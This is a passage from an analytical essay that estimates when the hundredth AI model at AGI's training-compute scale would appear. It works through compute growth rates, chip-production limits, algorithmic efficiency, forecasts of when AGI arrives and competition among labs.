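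Other estimates are slightly higher. A commenter on Nesov's essay argued for 1.56-fold yearly growth, because chip factories would keep expanding and chipmakers' profit margins would shrink. In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment grows 20% a year after 2030, and combining that with its 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar also gives 1.56-fold growth.

80,000 Hours gets an annual growth factor of about 1.5 from the limits on chip production. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so their production can't keep growing by displacing phone chips. New factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029, and chips themselves improve by perhaps 30% a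 year.

These estimates all put the hundredth model eight to ten years after the first. Growth could be faster than they assume if AI earned trillions of dollars, since TSMC has spent only $150 billion on equipment and buildings in five years and could then afford far more. But growth may already have slowed, as the largest known training run has grown 1.6-fold a year since Grok-3.

If AGI arrives while compute is still growing fast, its training scale becomes common within about five years, compared with about a decade if growth has already slowed. With seven models per band instead of 15, these times rise to about seven and 14 years.

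### A hundred models that can do the same thing

Most people care less about how much compute a model took than about what it can do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a capability to a third each year, the threshold falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year while the largest run rises by 0.61. The gap between them widens by 1.09, and the hundredth model with enough compute for the capability arrives after:

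√(200 ÷ (15 × 1.09)) = 3.5 years

That comes more than a year before the hundredth model of the same size. With 1.4-fold growth in compute and the same yearly gain in efficiency, it takes 4.6 years instead of 9.6.

The second figure is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better methods. If efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute, efficiency grows about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold, and the wait is 7.2 years. Enough compute still doesn't guarantee the capability.

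### How many large models exist when AGI arrives

The same method gives the number of models above 10^26 FLOP when AGI arrives. The next table assumes that the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.4-fold a year after that. The third column starts from Kumar and Manning's seven models in 2025. The fourth uses seven models per band and starts at the end of 2026 with a largest run of 10^27 FLOP and about ten models, which is closer to actual counts.

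| AGI arrives at the end of | Largest run by then (FLOP) | Models above 10^26, 15 per band | Models above 10^26, 7 per band | Year of the hundredth model at AGI's own scale, 15 per band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 × 10^27 | 50 | 20 | 2032 |
| 2030 | 3 × 10^29 | 180 | 80 | 2040 |
| 2033 | 9 × 10^29 | 350 | 160 | 2043 |
| 2047 | 10^32 | 1,400 | 650 | 2057 |

The first date is in line with the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, and the last is in line with the forecast by the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, assuming AGI comes this century.

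The lower count is safer for 2027 because the forecast already seems too high by about a factor of two. For 2047, neither number is very reliable. Both are based on the assumption that companies will still want ever larger training runs by then, but good training text may have run out long before.

In the last column, delaying AGI by three years, from 2027 to the end of 2030, delays the hundredth model of its size by nearly eight years. The second delay is longer because the fast growth lasts only until the end of 2030. An AGI trained in 2027 would have three years of that growth ahead of it, enough for about 40 models of its size by then.

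### Averaging over an uncertain date

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. A forecaster can give each row a probability, multiply it by the number of models and add up the results. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario before 2036 and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. Splitting the 40% evenly between 2027 and 2030, and using 2033 and 2047 for the other two groups, gives:

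0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 180 + 0.3 × 350 + 0.3 × 1,400 ≈ 570 models

With seven models per band, the average is about 260.

The average of 570 is easy to misread because nearly three quarters of it comes from the 2047 row, which has only a 30% chance. The median outcome is 350, and there is a 40% chance of 180 or fewer. The average also depends heavily on the odds, and 80,000 Hours says its percentages can move by 25 points depending on the day. Moving 25 points from the earliest group to the last raises the average to about 890, and moving them the other way lowers it to 250. Anyone planning for the number of large models should therefore use the whole list of outcomes, not just the average.

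It also matters that the average covers only worlds in which AGI arrives, because in the others there is no number of models "when AGI arrives".

### Why the date and the growth rate go together

Choosing an AGI date and a growth rate separately is simpler but gives misleading answers. If a forecaster gives fast and slow growth equal chances whatever the AGI date, the expected wait for the hundredth model at AGI's scale is always about seven years. The table instead gives five years for AGI in 2027 and nearly ten for AGI in 2047.

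Half of that forecast is also economically impossible. If the largest run kept growing 4.1-fold a year until 2047, it would use about 10^40 FLOP. Even if compute per dollar improved 1.49-fold every year, that run would cost roughly ten thousand times today's annual world output.

The dependence runs from growth to the date as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put it in mathematical form for METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only as fast as compute for experiments allows. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from about 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that one must be proportional to the other:

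future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does the growth in time horizons. With OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model's projected date for AI completing month-long tasks with 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

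The evidence for strict proportionality is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share their methods. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The steady trend they started from has since changed. According to 80,000 Hours, time horizons doubled every seven months before 2024 and have doubled every four months since, while growth in the largest known training run slowed.

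The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, that assumption will soon fail. But the direction of the effect seems right for the long timelines, where compute matters most. 80,000 Hours argues similarly, without equations, that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

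Progress in capabilities might slow later than growth in compute. Another commenter on Nesov's essay expected that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the chips they have. An AGI that arrives in 2031 could therefore result from the earlier, fast growth in compute, while more models of its scale appear only at the later, slower rate.

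### Competition, AGI's own effects and reused models

The number of models per band could change a lot. Kumar and Manning counted 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest for 2020 to 2023, so 15 is a fair average, though the counts vary widely. Their 90% interval for future years is roughly 6 to 35. At 4.1-fold growth, the hundredth model would arrive after three years with 35 models per band, and after more than seven years with six.

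They expected competition to increase because newcomers such as xAI and Mistral had joined the older labs. The chip figures are less encouraging for newcomers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the labs inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. Five labs of similar size would still produce about 15 models per band. If only two could afford the largest runs, there would be about six.

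AGI might change the growth rate. If it helped build chip factories and power plants so quickly that the largest run grew tenfold a year, the hundredth model would arrive after 3.7 years instead of 4.7. The difference is only a year, again because of the square root. AGI could just as easily reduce the number of models, because its owner might prefer to use new chips to run more copies of it and might outbid everyone else for them.

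The hundredth model may also come too late to matter. In a simple forecasting model by Tom Davidson, one of those Lifland and colleagues consulted, superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without more chips. By then, on the fast path, only about five AI models would have as much training compute as the first AGI.

Finally, developers increasingly improve old models instead of training new ones. 80,000 Hours says that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute. When a developer applies it to a new base model, the formula's count is still correct, because the result is one model with one compute total. But if half of all training compute went into further training of existing base models, there would be half as many new ones, and the wait for the hundredth model would rise from 4.7 years to 6.6.

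The first AGI could be an improved version of an older model. Suppose its total training compute were a tenth of the largest run's at the time. With 4.1-fold annual growth, the largest run would have passed that scale about 20 months earlier. A dozen models of that size would already exist when AGI arrived, and the hundredth would follow about three years later.
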